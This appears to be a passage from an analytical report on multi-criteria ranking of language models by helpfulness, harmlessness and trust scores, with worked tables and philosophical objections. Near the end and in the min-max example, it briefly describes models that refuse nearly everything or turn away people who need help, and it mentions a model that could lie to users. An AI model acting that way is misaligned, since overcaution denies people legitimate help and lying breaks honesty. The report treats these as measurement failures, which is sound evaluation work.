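Recomputing the ranking with subtraction throughout would test this explanation, but *RankLLM* reports only the closeness values, not the scores or weights used to calculate them. The weight formula it prints also differs from the standard one and, with twelve entries, gives weights that don't add up to 1. A more useful finding is that GLM-4 with the direct prompt never ranked below third.

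*Biological Sex Determination in Cadavers Using Deep Learning Algorithms* (2026) also uses entropy weights, in a VIKOR ranking of models that read CT scans, and states that these weights eliminate subjective bias. The weights remove one person's opinion about how important each criterion is, but they depend on which models someone chose to compare.

### Seven experts on trustworthiness

*Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren, 2025) gets its weights from seven experts in computer science and statistics, who compared fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety in pairs. The study used a "hesitant fuzzy" version of the analytic hierarchy process, which lets an expert answer with a range such as "at least high importance". Fairness received the most weight and explainability the least.

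The same experts then scored seven models from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The scores already shared a scale, so Aksoy and colleagues averaged them across experts and took the weighted sum:

| Model | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.99 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 4.94 |

These scores reflect the experts' opinions of the models, not test results. GPT-3.5 finished ahead of several much newer systems, so the experts may partly have favored models they knew. Aksoy and colleagues conclude that open models lag behind proprietary ones on trust, although Llama 3.1, an open model, scored higher than the proprietary Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

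GPT-4o came first under all eleven sets of weights tested. Ten sets gave a single criterion 90 or 99 percent of the weight, and one weighted the criteria equally. Seven experts gave whole-number scores, so two averages that differ must differ by at least 1/7 of a point, and the other criteria can't make up that gap when they share 1 percent of the weight. GPT-4o must therefore have been best, or tied for best, on every criterion. No choice of positive weights or distance exponent would have put another model ahead of it, so the elaborate weighting wasn't needed to find the winner.

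The weights do affect the lower ranks. DeepSeek V3 averaged only 3.00 for safety, which Aksoy and colleagues say raises significant concerns about high-stakes use. It still finished above Mistral Large 2 because its other scores made up for its low safety score.

The formula doesn't limit how far high scores on other criteria can offset a low safety score. If safety had a fifth of the weight, a model with the lowest possible safety score, 1, could overtake GPT-4o's overall score of 6.77 by averaging 8.3 on the other four criteria, and would then rank first for trustworthiness. Under the Chebyshev distance from a perfect 10 on every criterion, with equal weights, the same model would be as far from the ideal as possible, whatever its other scores. Setting a minimum safety score would be a simpler way to exclude it.

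### Trying many weights

Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, compares models under many random sets of weights instead of one chosen set. Each model's score is how often it has the highest weighted sum. Users who care more about some qualities can make the sampling favor larger weights for them. Steinle applied the method to two collections of trust tests, including DecodingTrust, which scores models from 0 to 100 on eight qualities such as privacy, fairness and three kinds of robustness.

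With equal weights, or with most of the weight on avoiding toxic output, Llama 2 came first. With most of the weight on robustness, GPT-4 narrowly did. The published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 show how far the weights have to move:

| Quality | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| Adversarial robustness | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 73.6 | 87.6 |
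| Robustness to misleading examples | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Privacy | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Machine ethics | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Fairness | 77.6 | 63.7 |

GPT-3.5 has a higher average score than GPT-4 (72.5 against 69.2). It is also closer to the ideal point, a score of 100 on every quality, with a distance of 86.5 against 94.7 at p = 2 and 53 against 59 at p = infinity. GPT-4 has the higher weighted sum only when the three kinds of robustness together get more than 59 percent of the weight, divided equally among them, and the other five qualities share the rest. For this pair, the ranking depends more on the weights than on the distance exponent.

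Steinle also found that about half of the Pareto-optimal models never won, even after 100 million draws, and concluded that Pareto-optimality is a poor test of trustworthiness. But a weighted sum can never select an unsupported option such as model B, whatever the weights. Minimising the Chebyshev distance from (100, 100) can select B, but if every split of the weight is equally likely, B wins only 22 percent of the draws, against 41 percent for C and 38 percent for A. B comes last, although it is the nearest model at equal weights, because counting wins favours models that suit strong preferences over one that is a decent second choice for nearly everyone.

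In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) ranked embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and sorting. They used public leaderboard scores from December 2025 and treated each dataset as a criterion. They applied five methods (a weighted sum, TOPSIS, VIKOR and two versions of PROMETHEE, which compares options in pairs) with each of three sets of weights, producing fifteen rankings. They also repeated the rankings on subsets of the datasets so that near-duplicates would not count several times.

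NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b was the only model that was consistently strong across tasks in all five languages studied closely. The correlation with the public leaderboard was between 0.93 and 0.97 for classification but only 0.45 to 0.72 for grouping English texts by topic.

This is a good way to find results that depend on the formula, but it has two limits. There was only one dataset for grouping texts in German, Hindi and Spanish, so all fifteen rankings had to agree. The weights were also either equal or computed from the scores, so the test doesn't cover people's disagreements about what matters.

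### Evolutionary Soups and pooled scaling

*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, August 2026), a study of training methods, uses distance from an ideal to compare systems on values. Its method starts with specialist versions of Llama 2 7B, each trained on one reward, and evolves small networks that control the blend of specialists at each layer. The user states weights for the rewards, and the method picks the evolved network that best suits those weights.

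Kong and colleagues compared this with five other methods on three tasks. Beaver has rewards for helpfulness and safety. Summary has rewards for quality, faithfulness and similarity to the source, and Assistant has rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They tried 11 sets of weights on Beaver and 21 on the other two. The average Chebyshev distances were as follows, with the average weighted sum on Assistant for comparison:

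| Method | Beaver | Summary | Assistant | Assistant, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.190 | 0.200 | 0.169 | 0.701 |
| HoE | 0.189 | 0.219 | 0.179 | 0.690 |
| MOD | 0.202 | 0.199 | 0.169 | 0.700 |
| RiC | 0.467 | 0.318 | 0.215 | 0.671 |
| MORLHF | 0.236 | 0.268 | 0.165 | 0.746 |

Lower distances and higher weighted sums are better. Evolutionary Soups has the smallest distance on all three tasks. MORLHF, which trains a separate model for every set of weights, has a higher weighted sum than Evolutionary Soups on Assistant. On Beaver, HoE ranks second by distance but fourth by weighted sum.

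Some sample answers from Beaver show how the choice of measure can affect which answer wins. One prompt asked for the best place to bury a body where nobody would find it. An answer that gave advice scored 1.00 for helpfulness, the highest in the test pool, and 0.20 for safety. A refusal scored 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.74 for safety. Under a weighted average with equal weights, the refusal wins by only 0.625 to 0.60, and the advice wins once helpfulness has 53 percent of the weight. Under the Chebyshev distance, the advice needs more than 62 percent. That is an improvement, but a user who gives helpfulness enough weight still gets the advice.

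The distances in the table depend on which methods Kong and colleagues included. They define the ideal as the highest attainable reward, but in practice they set the ends of each scale to the lowest and highest scores across all methods and random seeds. On Assistant, the highest harmlessness and humour scores both came from a single run of RiC, which states the desired rewards in the prompt. That run scored exactly 1 on both scales, with weights of 60 percent harmlessness and 40 percent humour.

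With all the weight on harmlessness, the five other methods scored between 0.72 and 0.76, so their distances were at least 0.24. If MOD's score of 0.765 was the best after RiC's, leaving RiC out would reduce MOD's distance to zero without any change in MOD's answers. It would also make a given difference in raw harmlessness count about 1.3 times as much.

Changes like these can reverse an order. Suppose that A, B and C come from three training methods, and that a fourth method produces model G, which refuses nearly everything and scores (40, 100). With min-max scaling over all the models and both weights at 1, the results are:

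| Model | Scaled shortfalls without G | Largest | Scaled shortfalls with G | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 1.00) | 1.00 |
| B | (0.58, 0.56) | 0.58 | (0.35, 0.65) | 0.65 |
| C | (1.00, 0) | 1.00 | (0.60, 0.20) | 0.60 |
| G | | | (1.00, 0) | 1.00 |

Adding G changes the winner from B to C. G raises the best harmlessness score from 92 to 100, which puts B further from the ideal, and widens the helpfulness range from 33 points to 55, so C's weak helpfulness counts for less.

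The comparison on Assistant also has a problem unrelated to scaling. Evolutionary Soups could choose the best match from its evolved set for each set of weights, while the other methods had to use the model they produced for those weights. RiC's unusual run scored 1 on two of the three rewards, so its weighted sum is at least 1 minus the weight on helpfulness. If RiC could choose among its own 21 runs, its average weighted sum would rise from 0.671 to at least 0.798, ahead of every other method. Its average distance would fall from 0.215 to at most 0.148, about level with Evolutionary Soups. (Choosing with the test scores in hand flatters RiC a little.)

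This doesn't make RiC the better method. The figures for a neighbouring run are consistent with a model that is almost perfectly harmless and humorous but hardly helpful at all, so the unusual run may come from a model that had stopped answering questions. Someone would have to read its answers to find out. If they are useless, a broken run set the scale for the others, and Kong and colleagues should exclude it when they set the endpoints of the scales.

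### What a ranking can support

Rankings of this kind can support a choice once someone has declared their priorities. A hospital that publishes its criteria, minimum scores, scales and weights can defend buying the top-ranked model, and people who disagree can see which number they would change. The rankings can't establish that the winning model has better values, because the order depends on the chosen weights as well as on the models. For example, model A beats model C in a weighted sum when helpfulness has more than 49 percent of the weight.

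EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, a preliminary ranking of 17 models from early 2026, comes close to making the larger claim. It gives models letter grades under the heading of a "Safe AI Certificate", for conduct such as respecting human rights and supporting democracy. For the leading models, the overall score is the plain average of three others:

| Model | Three scores | Overall | Largest shortfall from 100 |
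|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74, 100, 68 | 81 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71, 100, 66 | 79 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59, 100, 68 | 76 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60, 100, 64 | 75 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 57, 100, 64 | 74 | 43 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 swap places if the ranking uses each model's largest shortfall instead of an average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, stays ahead of the other four under any positive weights because it matches or beats each of them on all three scores. All five models score 100 on the middle score, so entropy weighting would give it zero weight and min-max scaling would divide by zero.

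Evaluators should report how systems compare on each score before reporting any total. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a weighted sum of seven scores for language models in finance, uses equal weights for its headline results and asserts that no plausible weights would reverse the gap between the leading models and an open-weight baseline. If the leading models are ahead on all seven scores, no set of weights, plausible or not, would reverse the gap. If they are behind on even one, a user who cares enough about that score has a reason to choose the baseline.

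## Whether values can be measured by distance, and how to check a result

Distance methods assume that a shortfall in one value can be weighed against a shortfall in another, and some philosophers deny this. They argue that certain values share no common scale, or that certain moral claims set limits that can't be traded off against other values. Others doubt that people who disagree about what a value means can share one ideal.

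### Values without a common scale

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two things *incommensurable* if no unit measures the value of both, and *incomparable* if no comparison holds between them. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. For example, justice and mercy share no unit, but a state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for the state's legitimacy than one meter maid's decision to let a driver off a ticket.

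Distance depends on the sizes of the shortfalls as well as their order, so the lack of a unit is enough to cause problems. Chang concludes that cost-benefit analysis, which also needs a unit, is at best a crude heuristic. In an earlier essay, *Introduction*, Chang was more lenient, arguing that cost-benefit analysis could probably work without a precise unit, though not without any comparison.

Two of the tools in this report, the Pareto-optimality test and minimum scores, need no common unit because they depend only on the order of the scores within each objective. Stretching the harmlessness scale to double the gap between A's 60 and B's 74 would leave all three invented models Pareto-optimal, and a minimum set between those two scores would still exclude only A.

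Joseph Raz's objection goes further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to.

No single distance formula can represent this judgement. With equal weights and an ideal of (100, 100), B and C tie at an exponent p of about 1.40, and a tenth of a point more helpfulness for C would break the tie. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the same objection to single-number rewards. Stating the values in words doesn't help either, because "be helpful and harmless" leaves open which of the two should take priority. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this point, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that basic values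 have no common measure.

Philosophers disagree about what Raz's example shows. John Broome and others think it is merely vague which career is better, as it can be vague whether someone is bald. Chang thinks such options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she says that ethics, law and economics all go wrong by assuming there are only three relations. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) suggest that ranking algorithms may need to allow parity as an output. VIKOR already does something similar when it returns A, B and C together, although it relies on an arbitrary threshold.

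### Does choosing settle the matter?

A common reply is that anyone who releases a model has already made the trade. A developer who chooses B over A gives up 19 points of helpfulness for 14 of harmlessness, so a point of harmlessness must be worth at least 1.36 points of helpfulness to them. Choosing B over C means giving up 18 points of harmlessness for 14 of helpfulness, so a point of harmlessness must be worth at most 0.78 points of helpfulness. No fixed rate fits both choices, so a developer who prefers B to both must think the rate depends on how well a model is already doing.

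The inference fails if the developer picked an option arbitrarily. Wang (2025) notes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deliberating. The choice looks the same in each case. A developer's choice therefore shows that they accepted a particular trade, but not that the trade was justified. Chang's example of a choice that needs justification is a piano competition, where the judge owes the loser a comparison of the two players' talent.

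Wang proposes that software should identify hard choices by keeping many reasonable sets of weights and calling an option better only if it ranks higher under all of them. Suppose helpfulness can reasonably have between 40 and 60 percent of the weight. In a weighted sum, A beats C when helpfulness has more than about 49 percent and loses when it has less, so neither counts as better. Giving C one more point of helpfulness raises that threshold only to 50 percent, so there is still no better option. C would need nearly 12 more points to win throughout the range, so the rule reproduces Raz's judgement about small improvements.

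Wang presents this as a concept and doesn't test it. The result also depends on which weights count as reasonable. If every possible weight does, the rule does little more than repeat the Pareto test, and if only one does, no choice counts as hard.

Wang's proposal is based on a philosophical model from Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. They measure the share of permissible orderings that favour one option over another, and call an option "almost better" if nearly all the orderings favour it. With p fixed at 2 and the same range of weights, B beats A under every weighting and beats C under 93 percent of them, so B is better than A and almost better than C. Because X can be almost better than Y, Y almost better than Z, and Z almost better than X, evaluators can't combine such results to infer how two options compare.

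### Limits that gains elsewhere can't buy off

Raz also argued that refusing to trade friends for money is part of what friendship is. Most people would be indignant at the suggestion that they might make such a trade. Chang disputes the argument in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*. The refusal alone doesn't show who is right, since people would also refuse if they thought the friendship was worth far more than the money. A developer can leave the dispute open, because on either account people would refuse any realistic offer.

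The philosopher James Griffin described a value that *trumps* another, so that any amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. Weights can imitate this on a bounded scale. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, giving harmlessness more than 100 times the weight of helpfulness makes one point of harmlessness outweigh any possible gain in helpfulness. But raising harmlessness from 98 to 99 would then take priority over helpfulness as strictly as raising it from 8 to 9, which few people want.

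Griffin's weaker idea, *discontinuity*, includes cases where enough of one value outranks any amount of another. This is closer to how people usually think about safety. No amount of helpfulness makes up for an unacceptable level of safety, but some trade-offs are reasonable once safety is above the acceptable level.

In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) makes the related objection that cost-benefit analysis helps to answer the "obvious question" of what to do, but not the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious wrongdoing. Distance methods have the same limitation, because there is always a nearest option. If three models all score 20 for harmlessness, the method still selects one of them.

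### A floor before any trade-off

Developers can respect such limits by applying them as constraints before they measure any distance. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a "non-negotiable floor" under which an AI system should be as competent as possible within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may draft a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but not invent a testimonial. If no answer satisfies every constraint, the system should refuse. Above the floor, they would let systems adapt to different views on matters such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

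In the invented example, a harmlessness floor of 70 removes A before anyone has chosen an exponent, a weight or a scale. A would fail even with a perfect helpfulness score. The floor also removes the harmful model D, which scored 20, so D's score no longer widens the scale. A strict first priority in goal programming would remove A too, but if every model failed, it would select the one closest to 70, whereas a floor would leave the developer with nothing to release.

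With A removed, a weighted sum selects B whenever helpfulness has more than about 56 percent of the weight. No choice of weights could select B before.

The result can also depend on whether the ideal is set before or after A is removed. B wins at p = 2 when distance is measured from (100, 100), with or without A. If the ideal is instead the best observed score on each objective, removing A lowers it from (95, 92) to (76, 92). B is then 18 points short on harmlessness and C is 14 short on helpfulness, so C wins at every exponent. Recalculating the ideal is defensible, since a helpfulness score of 95 is a dubious aim if only an unsafe model reaches it. Fixing the ideal in advance avoids this dependence on order.

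Where to set the floor is still a judgement. If it were set at 75, B would fail too, and C would win without any comparison. To the objection that their floor merely reflects Western culture, Kazeev and Phan reply that it does come from a tradition, but that each part depends on something outside people's preferences, as accuracy depends on the facts. A harmlessness score based on raters' opinions wouldn't meet that standard, though a count of injuries might. Kazeev and Phan also allow the strictness of enforcement to depend on what users will tolerate, which makes the floor partly negotiable.

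Their case for publishing the floor is stronger. They want developers to give reasons for each version and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it, which is hard to do when the norms are implicit in training data. The same argument supports explicit weights and exponents. Someone who thinks 70 is too low can propose 75 and see that the winner changes, a test that a reviewer's overall impression doesn't allow.

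### When people mean different things by harmlessness

A floor or an ideal is useful only if people agree on what the score measures. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) treats debates about the safety of AI systems as a problem of vagueness that runs through design, training and deployment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that everyone shares values such as justice and welfare only when those values are too abstract to serve as objectives.

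Suppose some reviewers think a chatbot causes harm by stating the dangerous dose of a drug, while others think it causes harm by withholding the dose from a worried parent. An ideal score of 100 then has no clear meaning. The developer can score the two kinds of harm separately and set a minimum score for each. If no model meets both minimums, people have to settle the disagreement.

### Varying the settings

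The simplest check on a result is to repeat the calculation with other exponents, weights and scales, and report how often each option wins. For the three models, measured from (100, 100), the percentages of weights under which each one wins are:

| Weight on helpfulness | p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 1 | 51 | 0 | 49 |
| 0 to 100% | 2 | 37 | 21 | 41 |
| 0 to 100% | infinity | 38 | 22 | 41 |
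| 40 to 60% | 1 | 54 | 0 | 46 |
| 40 to 60% | 2 | 0 | 93 | 7 |
| 40 to 60% | infinity | 0 | 97 | 3 |

At p = 2, B goes from the fewest wins to nearly all of them when the range of weights narrows. A developer should therefore choose and justify the range before seeing the results. Full rankings are also worth reporting, because win counts don't show how the other options placed. For example, with equal weights, A and B each come last at some exponents of 1 or more, but C never does.

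How much such checks change a decision depends on the options. Wrong weights rarely changed the best option in Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's experiment, and none of Aksoy and colleagues' weights moved GPT-4o out of first place. An option that does well on everything tends to stay best under these checks, but one that is strong on some values and weak on others may not.

### Publishing the Pareto-optimal set

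Evaluators can also publish every Pareto-optimal option with its score on each value, so readers can apply their own priorities. Wang describes a study of this kind by Bertsimas and colleagues, who used US registry data to simulate hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They identified the policies that were not Pareto-optimal and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

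This leaves the choice to people who can be held accountable for it, but the Pareto-optimal set alone doesn't show how hard that choice is. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options can be Pareto-optimal, though nobody would hesitate between them. The approach also takes time, and a self-driving car can't consult anyone before each manoeuvre, so people have to choose its policy in advance.

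### Adding and removing options

To test for rank reversal, an evaluator removes each option in turn and recalculates, then adds a very poor option and a very lopsided one. With the best observed scores as the ideal, equal weights and p = 2, B loses to either rival when the other is removed and wins only when both are present. If the ideal is (100, 100) instead, B beats each rival with or without the other. An evaluator who finds such a reversal should fix the reference point and the ends of the scales, and repeat the test.

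### Letting people revise their targets

Decision makers often learn what they want by seeing what is available. Wierzbicki, whose method lets them adjust their targets as they go, held that software shouldn't outguess them by modeling their preferences. Suppose the developer asks for 90 on both objectives, and the achievement function returns B. The developer finds B's harmlessness too low and asks for 70 on helpfulness and 95 on harmlessness, which returns C. C isn't helpful enough, so the developer asks for 80 on helpfulness and 85 on harmlessness, and the function returns B again.

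The developer now knows why B is preferable to C, which a single calculation wouldn't have shown. But someone could keep changing the targets until the method selects the model they already favoured. A published result should list every round, including the ones that selected a different model.

### The three models in one table

The table below gives the main results for A, B and C as an example of what a developer could publish. Except where noted, the weights are equal, the ideal is (100, 100) and both scales run from 0 to 100. The last column shows the results after applying a harmlessness floor of 70 and then recalculating any scale or reference point that depends on the list.

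| Setting | Winner | With the floor |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, or a weighted sum | A | C |
| p = 1.3 | C | C |
| p = 2 | B | B |
| p = infinity | B | B |
| Harmlessness weight doubled, p = 1 or 2 | C | C |
| Goals of 75 and 70 | B | B |
| Goals of 90 and 90, total shortfall | C | C |
| Goals of 90 and 90, largest shortfall | B | B |
| Goals of 90 and 90, helpfulness first | A | B |
| Harmlessness scale from 50 to 100, p = 2 | C | C |
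| Helpfulness scale from 50 to 100, p = 2 | A | B |
| Min-max scaling, p = 2 | B | B and C tie |
| Min-max scaling with D added, p = 2 | A | B and C tie |
| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 10 | B | B |
| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 100 | A | C |
| Standard TOPSIS | A, by 0.0001 | C |
| TOPSIS with fixed ends of 0 and 100 | B | B |
| VIKOR, v = 0.5 | All three tie | B and C tie |
| Five users' weights merged by median | A | C |
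| Five users' weights merged by mean | C | C |

The settings in which each model wins are more informative than the number of rows it wins, because whoever writes the table decides how many rows each kind of setting gets. A wins mostly where strong helpfulness can fully make up for weak harmlessness, or where the scale makes harmlessness count for less. The floor rules A out but doesn't decide between B and C. That choice depends mainly on whether the developer cares more about balance or about harmlessness above 70.

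### Whether the scores measure the right thing

All these checks take the scores as given, but the scores may be unstable. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models on three simulated dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval. They wrote five versions of each dilemma that differed only in wording, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of stakes. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points.

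That is the worst case, and both actions in each dilemma were defensible, so scores for plainly harmful requests may be steadier. Still, B is only 4 points above the floor, so if a reworded test lowered its harmlessness score by 5, C would be the only model left. Evaluators should repeat the tests in several wordings and report the range of scores before they vary any weights.

Even stable scores may measure the wrong thing. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where systems use past arrests as a stand-in for crime. Arrests partly reflect where the police already patrol, so the system sends more officers to the same places, and their arrests then seem to confirm the forecast. A ranking of such systems could stay the same under every exponent, weight and scale and still put the wrong one first.

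The same could happen with the invented models. If the harmlessness test mainly counted refusals, C might score 92 because it turns away people who need help. A model that came first under every setting would be the best only on the scores that someone chose to collect, so if nobody scored honesty, it could still lie to its users.
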